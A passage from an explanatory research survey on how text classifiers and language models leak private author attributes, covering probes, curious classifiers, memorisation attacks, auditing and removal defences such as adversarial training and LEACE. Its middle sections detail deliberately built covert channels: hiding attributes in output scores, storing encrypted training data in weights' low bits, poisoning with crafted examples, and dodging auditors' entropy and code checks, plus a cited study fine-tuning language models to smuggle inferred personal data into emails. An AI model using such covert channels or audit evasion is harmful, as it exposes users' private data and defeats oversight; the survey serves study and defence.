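The biographies may have lost more information than the Reddit comments because Zakizadeh and Pilehvar made five training passes through a much larger collection. The kind of information also matters. Gender is a strong signal in a biography, so there is more of it to weaken than there is of the fainter, more scattered clues to who wrote a Reddit comment. In *Shielded Representations* (2023), a probe on BERT recovered gender from these biographies 98.5% of the time before the researchers tried to remove it.

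### Ready-made embeddings and large language models

In some classifiers, the labels have no effect on the encoder. A developer can convert each text into a vector with a ready-made embedding model and train only a small classifier on those vectors. Everything a probe recovers from such a vector is inherited from the embedding model, because its weights never change. The same is true when a developer asks a large language model whether a comment is hateful, although the wording of the question may affect the hidden states.

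Agarwalla and Sayer tested a small embedding model, MiniLM, on more than a million Reddit comments. Its average lift, or gain in macro F1 over always guessing the more common group, was 0.254 for gender, 0.248 for whether the commenter was from the US, and 0.242 for whether the commenter was under 25. These gains look large partly because the baseline is weak. If two groups are equally common, always guessing one of them gives a macro F1 of 0.33, while tossing a coin gives about 0.5. A lift of 0.254 would then mean a score of 0.59, nine points better than the coin toss. The averages also cover only combinations of trait and community that had done well in earlier trials.

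Liu and colleagues tested much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, although these models summarised hospital records rather than classifying them. They probed the hidden state of the prompt's last token and the average hidden state across all the prompt's tokens, either of which a hospital might store. The prompt did not include the patient's race as a separate field.

| Recorded attribute in Llama's vectors | Chance | Last token | Average of all tokens |
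|---|---|---|---|
| Race, five categories | 20% | 21–24% | about 32% |
| Gender, two categories | 50% | 76.9% | 99.7% |

The race figures come from the original Llama, with different prompts and probes. The gender figures come from a version fine-tuned without any attempt to hide gender.

Information about race also seems to come from pretraining. Recovery from Llama's averaged tokens was still about 32% on validation data after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen's last token, it was 22.8% before fine-tuning and 23.1% after, a difference of nine out of 2,500 test records. But the researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of additional ones, a common way to save memory, which limits how far fine-tuning could have changed the vectors.

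The choice of vector mattered much more than the fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the last token's hidden state mainly serves to predict the next word, whereas an average includes a contribution from every word in the record. Gender is an extreme case because every record in the data set has a "Sex" section, so the averaged vector only had to preserve something the text states outright. For race, the probe had to rely mostly on indirect clues. Text search systems often store averaged vectors, and a classifier built on them may expose more private information than a classifier that uses a single token's vector.

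Some higher scores for chatbots are not comparable with those for classifiers. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), linear probes identified a user's demographic group with 100% accuracy by halfway through the models' layers. The researchers trained these probes on introductions, some of which stated the user's group. They also added a sentence that began "I think the" and named the attribute, which prompts the model to work out the user's group, while a classifier asked only about hate speech gets no such prompt.

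### Model size and amount of pretraining

*You Are What You Write* (2022) suggests that as pretrained models got better at encoding meaning, they also encoded more of an author's style, and so became more vulnerable to leaks. The evidence that larger models reveal more private information is mixed, partly because they usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too.

In artificial data, it is fairly clear that a narrower hidden representation leaves less room for information the label doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues generated strings of letters and trained LSTMs to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they reduced the width from 600 numbers to 10, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the "c" became harder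 to detect. Giving the probe more units did not reliably improve its accuracy.

More pretraining data also seems to increase recovery. Lauscher and colleagues compared models pretrained on 1 million to 30 billion words and calculated the average gain in the probe's F1 at each step.

| Increase in pretraining data | Average gain in F1 (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million words | 2.6 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2.0 |
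| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.3 |
| 1 billion to 30 billion | 8.6 |

All but the smallest of these models had the same number of layers and the same width, so size can't explain the gains after the first step. The last jump may not be due to the amount of training text alone. The models trained on up to 1 billion words learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, while the last one, RoBERTa, also learned from news and web pages, which are closer to the reviews and posts in the test.

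Better models did not consistently encode more about authors. The newest version of DeBERTa in the study was far better than RoBERTa at judging whether sentences are grammatical, but RoBERTa's vectors revealed gender and age about as well or better. Results also varied greatly with the source of the text. With RoBERTa-large, the probe's F1 for the author's gender was 80.7% on Facebook posts by public figures but 57.3% on posts by members of the US Congress, who tend to write more formally.

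Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that larger models store more gender information, but their figures for the final layer don't support this. Compression was 23.47 for the standard BERT and 23.08 for BERT-large, which has about three times as many weights. The difference they describe is in the first layers, where gender was easy to extract only from the larger model, and this would not help someone who receives only the final vector.

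The size of the observer's own model can also matter. *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack in which a language model reconstructs a text from its embedding, and the attacker then infers personal attributes from the reconstruction. The attack was more accurate with a larger attacking model and with a more expressive embedding model. Unlike a probe, it needed no examples labelled with the attribute. A classifier's stored vectors could therefore reveal more as attackers' models improve.

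## How incidental learning differs from deliberate leakage

A spam filter's vectors can reveal an author's age through either incidental learning or deliberate leakage, which differ in how the information gets there. In incidental learning, the classifier is trained only to predict the target label, and private information remains from the text or comes with features useful for that prediction. In deliberate leakage, someone adds something to make the model carry private information, such as a second term in the training objective, specially written training data or an extra component inside the model.

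Incidental learning and deliberate leakage both depend on spare capacity. Shmatikov and Song, in *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, discuss "unintentional" and "intentional" leakage under separate headings, but trace both to networks that can represent far more than their task requires. Ordinary training uses some of that capacity for features nobody intended the network to learn, and an attacker can deliberately use it to leak data.

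### Classifiers built to leak through their output

*Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) showed that a classifier's maker can learn a private attribute even when users run the classifier on their own devices and send the maker only its output. The maker has no hidden representation to probe, but can train the classifier to encode the attribute in the output. The paper's name comes from cryptography, where an honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn as much as possible from what it receives.

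Let $F$ be the classifier, $\bar{y}$ the label it predicts, and $G$ a decoder with which the maker guesses $s$ from the output. On test data, $F$ is $\delta^y$-honest and $\delta^s$-curious if

$$\Pr[\bar{y} = y] \geq \delta^y \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[G(F(x)) = s] \geq \delta^s.$$

"Honest" here means only that the classifier is accurate. The decoder can always guess the most common value, so every classifier counts as curious to some degree, and $\delta^s$ has to be compared with the majority baseline or an ordinary classifier.

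To train a curious classifier, the maker looks for an output $\hat{y}$ that minimises

$$\beta^x I(\hat{y}; x) - \beta^y I(\hat{y}; y) - \beta^s I(\hat{y}; s),$$

where the three weights $\beta$ set the importance of compressing the input, predicting the label and revealing the attribute. Ordinary training has no last term, so $\beta^s = 0$. In practice, Malekzadeh and colleagues train $F$ and $G$ together and lower the classifier's loss when the decoder guesses correctly. Adversarial training uses a similar pair of networks for the opposite purpose, and raises the encoder's loss when the second network succeeds.

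A simpler method for an attribute with two values uses the classifier's confidence. A spam filter could assign spam probabilities near 95% or 5% to emails by older people, and near 75% or 25% to emails by younger people. The verdict depends only on which side of 50% the probability falls, so the filter can be just as accurate. Its maker can then read the author's age group from how far the probability is from 50%.

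Raw scores, or logits, leave even more room to encode an attribute. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so scores of 2 and −1 give the same 95% probability of spam as scores of 7 and 4. A filter can therefore encode an attribute by raising or lowering both scores by the same amount, without changing the probabilities.

The main experiments used CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. An ordinary network detected smiles with 92.2% accuracy, and the curious networks in the table did so with 91.8% to 92.4% accuracy. The table shows how often a decoder correctly inferred another attribute from the raw scores.

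| Private attribute | Ordinary classifier | Curious classifier | Classifier trained directly on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 68.2% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The curious classifiers revealed each attribute almost as well as a network trained only to predict that attribute. The ordinary classifier's scores revealed little or nothing beyond what could be inferred from whether the person was smiling. When the decoder received probabilities instead of raw scores, its accuracy on gender was 68.20% in all five runs, so it was probably predicting the more common gender every time. Its 79.6% accuracy on open mouths is only slightly higher than the 77.5% that someone could have achieved on the training images by knowing only whether each person was smiling.

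A hidden layer reveals much more than an ordinary output, as with Parikh and colleagues' chest X-rays. Malekzadeh and colleagues also tried to recover race from the outputs of gender classifiers trained on UTKFace, the face dataset on which Song and Shmatikov had probed the hidden representation.

| What the observer receives | Accuracy on race |
|---|---|
| Nothing (majority baseline) | 42.5% |
| Ordinary classifier's raw scores | 43.9% |
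| Ordinary classifier's hidden representation | 62.2% |
| Curious classifier's raw scores | 74.0% |
| Photograph, with a classifier trained on race | 80.7% |

The networks and test images differed, so small gaps mean little, but all the gender classifiers were about 90% accurate. The curious classifier put more information about race into two numbers than Song and Shmatikov's probe found in a whole hidden layer, but only when it output raw scores. When Malekzadeh and colleagues restricted the output to probabilities and gave gender and race equal weight, recovery of race was only 50.9%, and accuracy on gender fell to 87.6%.

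Their experiments were all on faces. They suggested, but did not build, a text version in which a tool runs in the browser and tells users how positive their writing sounds, and its maker collects the outputs "to improve their service". More recently, *Synthesis Smuggling* (2026) fine-tuned language models to take personal attributes inferred from a conversation and hide them in the emails the models wrote.

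### Models made to store their training data

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, studied a different kind of deliberate leakage. A company trains a classifier on private documents using someone else's code. The code runs in a sealed environment and cannot send anything out, but its author later gets the trained model, or can at least query it. The code's author therefore writes it to make the model store the documents' contents in a form the author can recover.

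One method writes training documents into the model's weights after training. Each weight is a 32-bit number, and its last bits barely affect predictions. A classifier for posts from 20 internet newsgroups had 2.6 million weights, and replacing the last 22 bits of each made room for 57 million bits, enough for 70% of the compressed training set. The altered model's accuracy was 80.60%, compared with 80.58% for an ordinary model.

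Two other methods add a term to the training objective that pushes the weights towards values that encode the documents. A fourth adds fake documents to the training data, with labels that encode the secret, and leaves the objective and the training algorithm unchanged. The attacker later submits the same fake documents and reads the secret from the predicted labels. This is slow with a two-label classifier because each query reveals only one bit. A word takes 17 bits, so the first 100 words of one film review take 1,700 queries. By adding about 24,000 fake reviews, nearly as many as the real ones, Song and colleagues stored the openings of 14 reviews, and roughly 90% of the recovered words were correct. Accuracy on sentiment fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

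The fourth method shows why a definition of deliberate leakage has to include the training data. Its loss uses only the labels, as in ordinary training, but someone chose some of those labels to encode a secret.

These text classifiers were linear models that used word counts, so they had no hidden layer to probe. They leaked training documents, whereas a curious classifier or an incidental leak exposes facts about new inputs. The closest incidental counterpart is unintended memorisation, which Elmahdy, Inan and Sim used in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) to recover missing words from some training texts.

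### Objective, channel and strength

Computer security researchers distinguish side channels, through which information escapes as a by-product of normal operation, from covert channels, which someone sets up to send it secretly. Song and colleagues use this distinction to separate their attack from membership inference, and it also fits the difference between incidental and deliberate leakage.

| | Incidental learning | Curious classifier | Model made to store training data |
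|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Predict the label | Predict the label and reveal $s$ | Predict the label and store documents |
| Information exposed | Facts about new inputs | Facts about new inputs | Training texts |
| Main channel | Hidden representation | Output | Weights or output |
| Strength | From almost nothing to the level of direct training | Close to direct training when raw scores are available | Up to 70% of a text collection |
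| Maker's knowledge | May be unaware | Chooses the attribute and has a decoder | Chooses the content and knows how to extract it |
| What an auditor could find | Ordinary code and data | An extra objective, or unusually revealing outputs | Extra code or data, and sometimes unusual weights |

Incidental learning can expose a private attribute as strongly as some deliberate leakage does. Elazar and Goldberg's probe on DeepMoji recovered the race label slightly better than direct training did, although nobody had built DeepMoji to reveal it. Deliberate leakage is more dependable because the maker can choose the attribute and raise its weight in training until the decoder can recover it.

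Deliberate leakage can also limit who is able to read the hidden data. Song and colleagues encrypted documents before hiding them in the last bits of the weights, so only someone with the key could read them. Information learned incidentally isn't encrypted this way, so anyone able to train a probe can look for it.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

A probe's score on a hidden representation cannot by itself show whether a leak is deliberate. A curious classifier computes its output from $h(x)$, so anything the output reveals about $s$ must also be in $h(x)$:

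$$I(\hat{y}; s) \leq I(h; s).$$

A probe on the hidden layer should therefore succeed on a curious classifier, but it often succeeds on an ordinary one too. If an auditor recovers authors' ages from a sentiment classifier 65% of the time, the designer may have intended this, or the classifier may just have retained clues to age such as "lol".

Testing the output is more informative. Ordinary outputs tend to reveal little beyond the label, so an output that reveals the author's age would be suspicious. The auditor would still need to allow for any correlation between age and the label, preferably by training an ordinary classifier of the same design on the same data and comparing how much the two classifiers' outputs reveal about age. A large difference would be good evidence that the suspect classifier was also trained to leak age, though an auditor without the original training data could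 mistake the effect of different data for deliberate leakage.

The auditor also has to test for the right attribute. Malekzadeh and colleagues point out that users may not know which attribute a classifier hides, and that the companies under suspicion own most of the data needed for testing, which must be labeled for several attributes. They suggest letting regulators query commercial classifiers with their own test sets.

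High output entropy is an unreliable sign of a curious classifier. Curious classifiers tend to have less certain outputs because those outputs encode both the label and the hidden attribute. In one test, where the label was age and the hidden attribute was race, the average output entropy was 0.48 bit for an ordinary classifier and 0.63 bit for a curious one. But adding a penalty for uncertainty lowered the curious classifier's entropy to 0.36 bit, below that of the ordinary one, while recovery of race fell only from 83.0% to 82.0%.

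Inspecting the code is the most direct approach, because the difference lies in how the model was made, but it can also fail. Song and colleagues note that the terms they added resemble ordinary regularisation, and that adding artificial examples to training data is common. Some of their methods distorted the distribution of the weights, but an auditor could notice this only by knowing how that model's weights are usually distributed. The weights of models trained on artificial examples showed no visible difference.

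### Private attributes as input

Designers sometimes use private information openly without wanting to expose it. Coavoux and colleagues trained a second set of review classifiers that received the reviewer's gender and age band as two extra tokens before the text. Earlier research had found that such information could improve text classification. The classifiers were still trained to predict only the review score. The table shows the best probe's accuracy with and without the extra tokens.

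| Country | Age: text only | Age: with tokens | Gender: text only | Gender: with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 63.4% | 75.3% | 62.0% | 68.5% |
| France | 60.6% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Germany | 58.6% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| UK | 61.8% | 63.5% | 59.9% | 66.4% |
| US | 63.9% | 74.9% | 64.7% | 81.3% |

Recovery of age rose by 11.9 points in Denmark and 11.0 in the US. The probe for American reviewers' gender outperformed the model trained to predict gender from the text alone, which scored 74.1%. That model had to infer gender from the reviewer's writing, whereas the classifier had received gender as an input.

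The amount of information the classifiers lost is more surprising. A good probe could have reached 100% if the vector had preserved both tokens, yet in France and Germany recovery of gender stayed at the majority baseline. The tokens came before the review, so every later word could weaken their trace in the LSTM's vector, and they evidently did little to help predict the score. Accuracy on the score changed by half a point or less in four countries and rose by 2.4 points in France. Recovery of age fell in France, but only by about 40 of 1,141 test reviews, which may be chance.

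The designer deliberately put the information into these classifiers, but it remained in the hidden representation incidentally. A company that adds age to improve its predictions may not want to reveal it to whoever receives the vectors. But it can foresee that risk much more easily than a company that supplies only text.

### When only some of the people involved intend the leak

In collaborative training, one participant can add a private aim to a model that everyone else is training for the label. Melis and colleagues describe an attacker who attaches a second classifier to a local copy of the shared model and trains the copy on

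$$\alpha L(x, y) + (1 - \alpha) L(x, p),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $p$ is a property of the data, such as who wrote a text. The attacker sends the resulting updates to the others, and the shared model learns to separate data with the property from data without it. The attacker breaks no rule of the procedure, since each participant is free to compute updates privately. With $\alpha = 0.7$, Shmatikov and Song report, the attack taught a shared gender classifier to recognise race as well. The other participants might later find this information with a probe and reasonably, but wrongly, take it for a side effect of learning gender.

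A deliberate leak can also spread to a model whose developer did not intend it. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a student network to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a smile detector to reveal gender through its probabilities, then trained a student half its size to imitate it on unlabelled photographs. A decoder built for the teacher recovered gender from the teacher's outputs 92.7% of the time and from the student's 91.6% of the time. The leak would look incidental from the student's training alone, but the teacher's developer created it deliberately, so the teacher's training has to be considered too.

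### Knowing about an incidental leak, and exploiting one

Suppose an email company trains an ordinary spam filter, runs a probe, and discovers that the stored vectors reveal users' ages. If it keeps the vectors because they might be useful for advertising, the filter still learned age incidentally, but the company is now responsible for a leak it knows about. If the company instead trains ten filters and releases the one that reveals age best, it has added a second aim through its choice, even though each filter was trained only on the label. Malekzadeh and colleagues did something similar as part of their attack, keeping the version of each network with the best combined score on the label and the private attribute.

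An outsider can exploit an incidental leak without the maker's knowledge. Coavoux and colleagues imagine an eavesdropper who intercepts vectors on their way to a server. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) considers a similar setting in which the attacker may be either an eavesdropper or the service that receives the vectors. According to Song and Shmatikov, an attacker can train a probe on labelled texts from a different data set than the target's, but Barrett and colleagues' gender and age probes mostly failed when the source changed.

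The eavesdropper and anyone who repurposes a sentiment classifier to identify authors act deliberately, but the information they exploit may still be incidental. "Incidental" describes the origin of the information, not the intentions of whoever reads it. A leak is no less harmful for being incidental. If an insurer learns from a vector that a customer is ill, it doesn't matter to the customer whether anyone designed the encoder to reveal the illness.

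Song and Shmatikov argue that it may be impossible to list everything a trained model has learned, and that regulators should therefore focus on how organisations use their models. Such rules could cover a company that knowingly leaves a leak in place, without requiring proof of how the leak arose. They would do less against an eavesdropper, who can ignore them.

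## Whether the private information can be removed

Rules cannot stop an eavesdropper, so a developer worried about stored or transmitted vectors has to make the vectors less revealing. The developer can change how the encoder trains, alter the finished vectors, or rewrite the text before the encoder receives it. Researchers have tried all three since 2018. They often made a private attribute harder to recover, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy, but the protection tended to weaken when someone tried a new probe or a different vector from the same model.

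### Adversarial training and gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the private attribute from $h(x)$ while the classifier is still learning. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the encoder and classifier, and $\phi$ for those in the adversary, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda \log q_\phi(s \mid h_\theta(x))\right].$$

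Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the adversary assigns as high a probability as possible to the true value of $s$. It adjusts the encoder's parameters $\theta$ to predict the label and to make the adversary fail, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second objective.

Most text experiments use gradient reversal to train the encoder and the adversary together. A layer between them passes $h(x)$ forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients that come back through it by $-\lambda$. The adversary therefore improves as usual, while the encoder moves in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

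The ideal case shows what this objective adds to ordinary training. Suppose the adversary is always the best predictor in its family $\mathcal{V}$. Its average log-probability is then $-H_{\mathcal{V}}(s \mid h)$, and the encoder minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to s) - \lambda\, H_{\mathcal{V}}(s).$$

The last term does not depend on the encoder, so the objective penalizes usable information about $s$, which ordinary training does not. But the penalty covers only information that the adversary's type of network can use, and in practice the adversary is never quite the best network of that type because the encoder keeps changing.

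An encoder can also defeat an adversary without removing the private information. Suppose one number in $h(x)$ is positive for authors over 35 and negative for younger ones. Once the adversary learns this rule, the encoder can reverse the signs. The adversary is then wrong about every author, but the number still reveals age just as clearly, and a new probe would soon classify every author correctly.

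In 2018, Li and colleagues reported encouraging results from training review-score classifiers against one private attribute at a time. Accuracy at predicting the reviewer's location fell from 53.4% to 22.1%, close to the majority baseline of 20.0%. For gender it fell from 66.9% to 62.9% (baseline 62.3%), and for age from 65.3% to 61.1% (baseline 57.8%). The classifiers predicted review scores about as well as before. However, the accuracies for private attributes are those of the adversaries used in training, which may have been failing for the reason just described.

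### What a fresh probe recovers

To check whether the private information had been removed, Elazar and Goldberg used a fresh probe of the same design as the adversary. The probe recovered race from the sentiment classifier 56.0% of the time, although the adversary had ended at 49.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way. In the other three combinations, the adversary also ended near 50% and the fresh probe scored well above it.

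| Label and attribute | Label accuracy: ordinary | Label accuracy: adversarial | Fresh probe: ordinary | Fresh probe: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the private information. It cut the probe's margin over guessing by 59% for race in the sentiment classifier, but by only 16% for gender. A developer who watched the adversary's accuracy during training would have thought all four attributes had been removed.

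Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They increased its hidden units from 300 to as many as 8,000, raised $\lambda$, and combined several adversaries with different random starting weights. Five adversaries together reduced recovery of race from the sentiment classifier to 54.8% and recovery of gender to 54.1%. With ten, the classifier could not learn its label at all, and the same happened to the sentiment classifier when $\lambda$ reached 5. Some changes increased recovery. With a 5,000-unit adversary, for example, age was recoverable 60.2% of the time, slightly more than with no adversary. The lowest figures probably understate recovery slightly, since they are the best of more than a dozen settings compared on the same tweets.

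The gap could be due to overfitting, if the encoder and adversary remove the private information completely from the training tweets but not from new ones. To test this, the researchers trained new probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The probes still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information had survived even in tweets that the adversary had processed many times.

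They also tested which part of the encoder still leaked race. When they combined the word vectors of an ordinary encoder with the LSTM of one trained against five adversaries, a probe recovered race 59.3% of the time. With the adversarially trained word vectors and the ordinary LSTM, it did so 67.8% of the time. Most of the leak therefore came from the way the LSTM combined words, though the word vectors also contributed. Tweets that probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed, perhaps because training had updated the vectors of rare words too few times to neutralise them.

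The remaining information may not endanger people outside the data set. Barrett and colleagues found that probes on the mention classifiers trained to hide gender and age also generalised poorly to new texts.

### What hiding an attribute costs

Song and Shmatikov applied adversarial training to both of their text classifiers. On Twitter, recovery of the author fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%, while accuracy on the target label, the author's age band, fell from 76.2% to 58.0%. The classifier lost 59% of its advantage over the majority baseline, while the probe that recovered the author lost 13% of its own. The trade-off was much better on Yelp, where recovery of the author fell from 33.1% to 27.3% and accuracy on the review score fell only from 57.8% to 56.8%.

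The relation between author and label probably explains much of this difference, since a Twitter author's identity determines the age band, while authorship and score are almost unrelated on Yelp. A stronger adversary damaged the Twitter classifier further with little or no gain in privacy, and made the author easier to recover on Yelp.

Song and Shmatikov also showed that a fresh probe can underestimate how much private information remains. In a method they call de-censoring, the attacker trains a separate network to recognise authors from labelled texts, then trains a transformation $T$ that takes the protected vector and approximates the vector this other network would produce for the same text. A probe on $T(h)$ identified the author 36.6% of the time on Twitter and 31.4% on Yelp, which undid about half of the protection on Twitter and 70% on Yelp. Because $T$ receives only the protected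 vector, the extra information about the author must already have been in that vector, in a form the fresh probe had failed to use.

"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" concludes that overlearning is "intrinsic for some tasks", but one of its image experiments is a notable exception. A network was trained to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, with penalties on the information its internal vector held about the type of scene and about the photograph as a whole. The penalties reduced a probe's accuracy at recovering the scene type from 31.0% to 2.3%, and lowered the network's accuracy on its own task by 1.6 points. Always guessing the most common scene type would score 1.4%, and knowing the indoor/outdoor label could at most double that, so the probe recovered almost nothing beyond what that label reveals. De-censoring, which transforms the vector to make the scene type easier to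 recover, raised the probe's accuracy only to 3.1%. The paper reports no results for this method on text.

When an attribute correlates with the label, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If $h(x)$ contains nothing about $s$, the classifier must give the positive label to both groups at the same rate. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the true shares of positive texts in the two groups, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the classifier's error rates. A classifier's positive rate in a group can differ from the true share by no more than its error rate there, so

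$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

Parikh and colleagues use this known result to argue against hiding demographic information completely. On Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment data, which has an 80/20 skew, a classifier that fully hides race must have group error rates that add up to at least 60%. If the two groups are the same size, its accuracy cannot exceed 70%. The ordinary classifier reached 79.5%, and race was recoverable 73.5% of the time. With five adversaries, accuracy fell to 71.5%, close to that limit, but race was still recoverable 58.6% of the time. The lost accuracy may not have been worth keeping, since it came from a correlation that may not hold elsewhere.

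A weaker goal is to hide the attribute only among texts with the same label. In one of Parikh and colleagues' tests on tables of personal records, hiding group membership completely lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.90 to 0.71, while hiding it only within each label lowered it to 0.89. But with the weaker goal, someone who receives the vector can still infer group membership through the label. A probe scored 0.68 in that test, where 0.5 is chance.

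Random noise removes private information less selectively than gradient reversal does. *CAPE* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia) tested both on BERT vectors of British customer reviews. Gradient reversal alone reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 65.9% to 63.2% and barely changed the accuracy of predicting the review score. Combining it with noise reduced gender accuracy to 60.3% but lowered review score accuracy by about seven points.

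The noise seems to have made the vectors nearly useless. With noise alone, the classifier had an accuracy of 74.4% and an F1 of 0.635. A program that always predicts the most common score, and is right 74.4% of the time, has a weighted F1 of

$$0.744 \times \frac{2 \times 0.744}{1 + 0.744} = 0.635.$$

With noise alone, the gender results (60.5% accuracy and an F1 of 0.754) likewise match those of a program that always names the same gender. If 60.5% is the baseline, gradient reversal had already halved the leak with almost no loss in performance. But the attacking classifier appears to have been the one used in training, so a newly trained one might recover more.

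### Defences with and without a list of attributes

An adversary needs training texts labelled with the attribute it is supposed to hide. Song and Shmatikov trained some of their gender classifiers on photographs of people of a single race. No adversary could have learned to detect race from those photographs, but the classifiers' vectors still revealed it. Developers also have to name every private attribute in advance, and they will miss some.

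In 2018, Coavoux and colleagues compared three defences, one of which needs no list of private attributes. The first, multidetasking, is a form of adversarial training that rewards the encoder when the adversary assigns a high probability to the wrong values of the private attributes. This directly encourages the sign-reversing trick, although they then measured the result with a fresh probe.

Adversarial generation replaces the adversary with a language model trained to reconstruct the whole text from $h(x)$, one character at a time. The encoder's loss rises when the reconstruction succeeds. An ideal generator would have an average loss of $H(x \mid h)$, so raising that loss lowers $I(h; x)$, the quantity that the information bottleneck penalises. In principle this protects any attribute, but the incentive to hide a particular one is weak, because a text takes hundreds of bits to specify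 and an author's age band accounts for at most one bit.

Declustering uses no second network. It draws pairs of training texts and pushes their vectors apart if the texts share private attributes. If $a$ is the share of attributes on which texts $x$ and $x'$ agree, the loss is

$$-\log P(y \mid x) + \alpha\,(0.5 - a)\,\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert^2.$$

When all the attributes match, $a = 1$ and the loss falls as the vectors move apart. The published formula replaces $a$ with the share of attributes that differ, which would pull matching texts together. This is presumably a misprint, since the method usually improved privacy.

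The table gives the change in the classifier's accuracy, followed by the change in privacy, both in percentage points. A positive change in privacy means a fresh probe did worse. The figures for reviews are averages over the five countries.

| Texts | Multidetasking | Adversarial generation | Declustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG news | −14.5 / +14.5 | +0.2 / −7.8 | −2.5 / +8.6 |
| DW news | −5.7 / +21.7 | +5.9 / +13.1 | −5.4 / +18.4 |
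| Blog posts | −0.8 / +3.4 | +1.1 / +0.9 | −0.2 / +1.2 |
| Reviews | 0.0 / +0.4 | +0.3 / +0.3 | −0.4 / +0.5 |

None of the defences helped much on the reviews, which had leaked little. They had large effects on news, but also made the classifiers much less accurate. On AG, multidetasking lowered the probe's F-score for names to 51.8%, about the same as always guessing the more common answer. But it also lowered topic accuracy to 62.0%, only slightly better than the 57.8% achieved by always guessing the most common topic.

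On DW, multidetasking reduced the probe's F-score to zero, so the probe never correctly reported a name. The protection may still be incomplete, because a probe will answer "absent" every time, and score zero, whenever the evidence leaves each name's probability below 50%, even if the vectors make some names much more likely than others.

Adversarial generation had the most erratic results. It improved both accuracy and privacy on DW but made names easier to recover on AG. When the classifier also received the reviewer's age and gender as input, adversarial generation lowered average privacy for the French reviews by 6.4 points, and declustering lowered it by 18.2. Coavoux and colleagues chose encoder sizes by accuracy alone, so considering privacy too might have avoided the worst cases.

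### Linear erasure

A developer can also leave the encoder alone and edit its vectors afterwards. *Amnesic Probing* used a method of this kind called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which dates from 2020. Each round takes the weights $w$ of a linear probe trained to predict $s$ and replaces every vector with

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w.$$

One way to remove private information is to train a linear probe to predict it from the classifier's vectors, then remove each vector's component in the probe's direction $w$. That probe no longer works on the new vectors, but later probes may still find the information. Removing everything they find can take many rounds, and these may also delete directions needed to predict the label.

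LEACE, a method from 2023, needs only one step to remove the information a linear probe could use. It relies on the fact that if two groups have the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess. The loss is a convex function of the probe's score, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing every score in a group with the group's average score cannot raise that group's average loss. Both groups have the same average score, so the probe does at least as well by giving everyone that score. LEACE computes the smallest linear adjustment, in mean squared distance, that makes the group averages equal. For an attribute with two values, it removes a single direction.

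Two groups with equal averages can still differ in many other ways. In the earlier example of two numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$, the author is over 35 exactly when the signs match. Each number averages zero in both age groups, so LEACE changes nothing, and an MLP still recovers the age group every time.

Even a linear rule can sometimes recover the private information if it is chosen for accuracy instead of low loss. Suppose a number is $-1$ with probability $2/3$ and $2$ with probability $1/3$ for younger authors, and $1$ with probability $2/3$ and $-2$ with probability $1/3$ for older ones. The number averages zero in both groups, but guessing "older" when it is positive and "younger" when it is negative is right two thirds of the time.

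Linear erasure is better at preventing a classifier from using private information than at preventing an attacker from recovering it. If the classifier's final layer is linear, erasure guarantees that the layer gives the same average score to the two groups defined by the private attribute. But an attacker can also use nonlinear probes, which may still recover the information.

Liu and colleagues tested several ways of editing vectors from their medical summariser. The most effective method removed directions found by principal component analysis, which reduced a linear probe's accuracy on race to 20.5%, where chance is 20%. An MLP scored 21.2%, which they take as a sign that some nonlinear information survived. But with 2,500 test records the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the MLP's score may also be due to chance. In theory, nonlinear probes can recover information that linear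 probes miss, but this experiment gives little evidence of how large the difference is in practice.

### Protecting one vector and exposing another

Liu and colleagues' main method fine-tunes the summariser with an adversary attached to one vector, the hidden state of the prompt's last token. This had little effect on the summaries and reduced recovery of race from that vector to 20.3%, close to chance, compared with 23.0% after ordinary training. Recovery from the average of all the token vectors was still about 32%. A hospital that tested the last token's vector but stored the average would underestimate how easily race could be recovered from its stored data.

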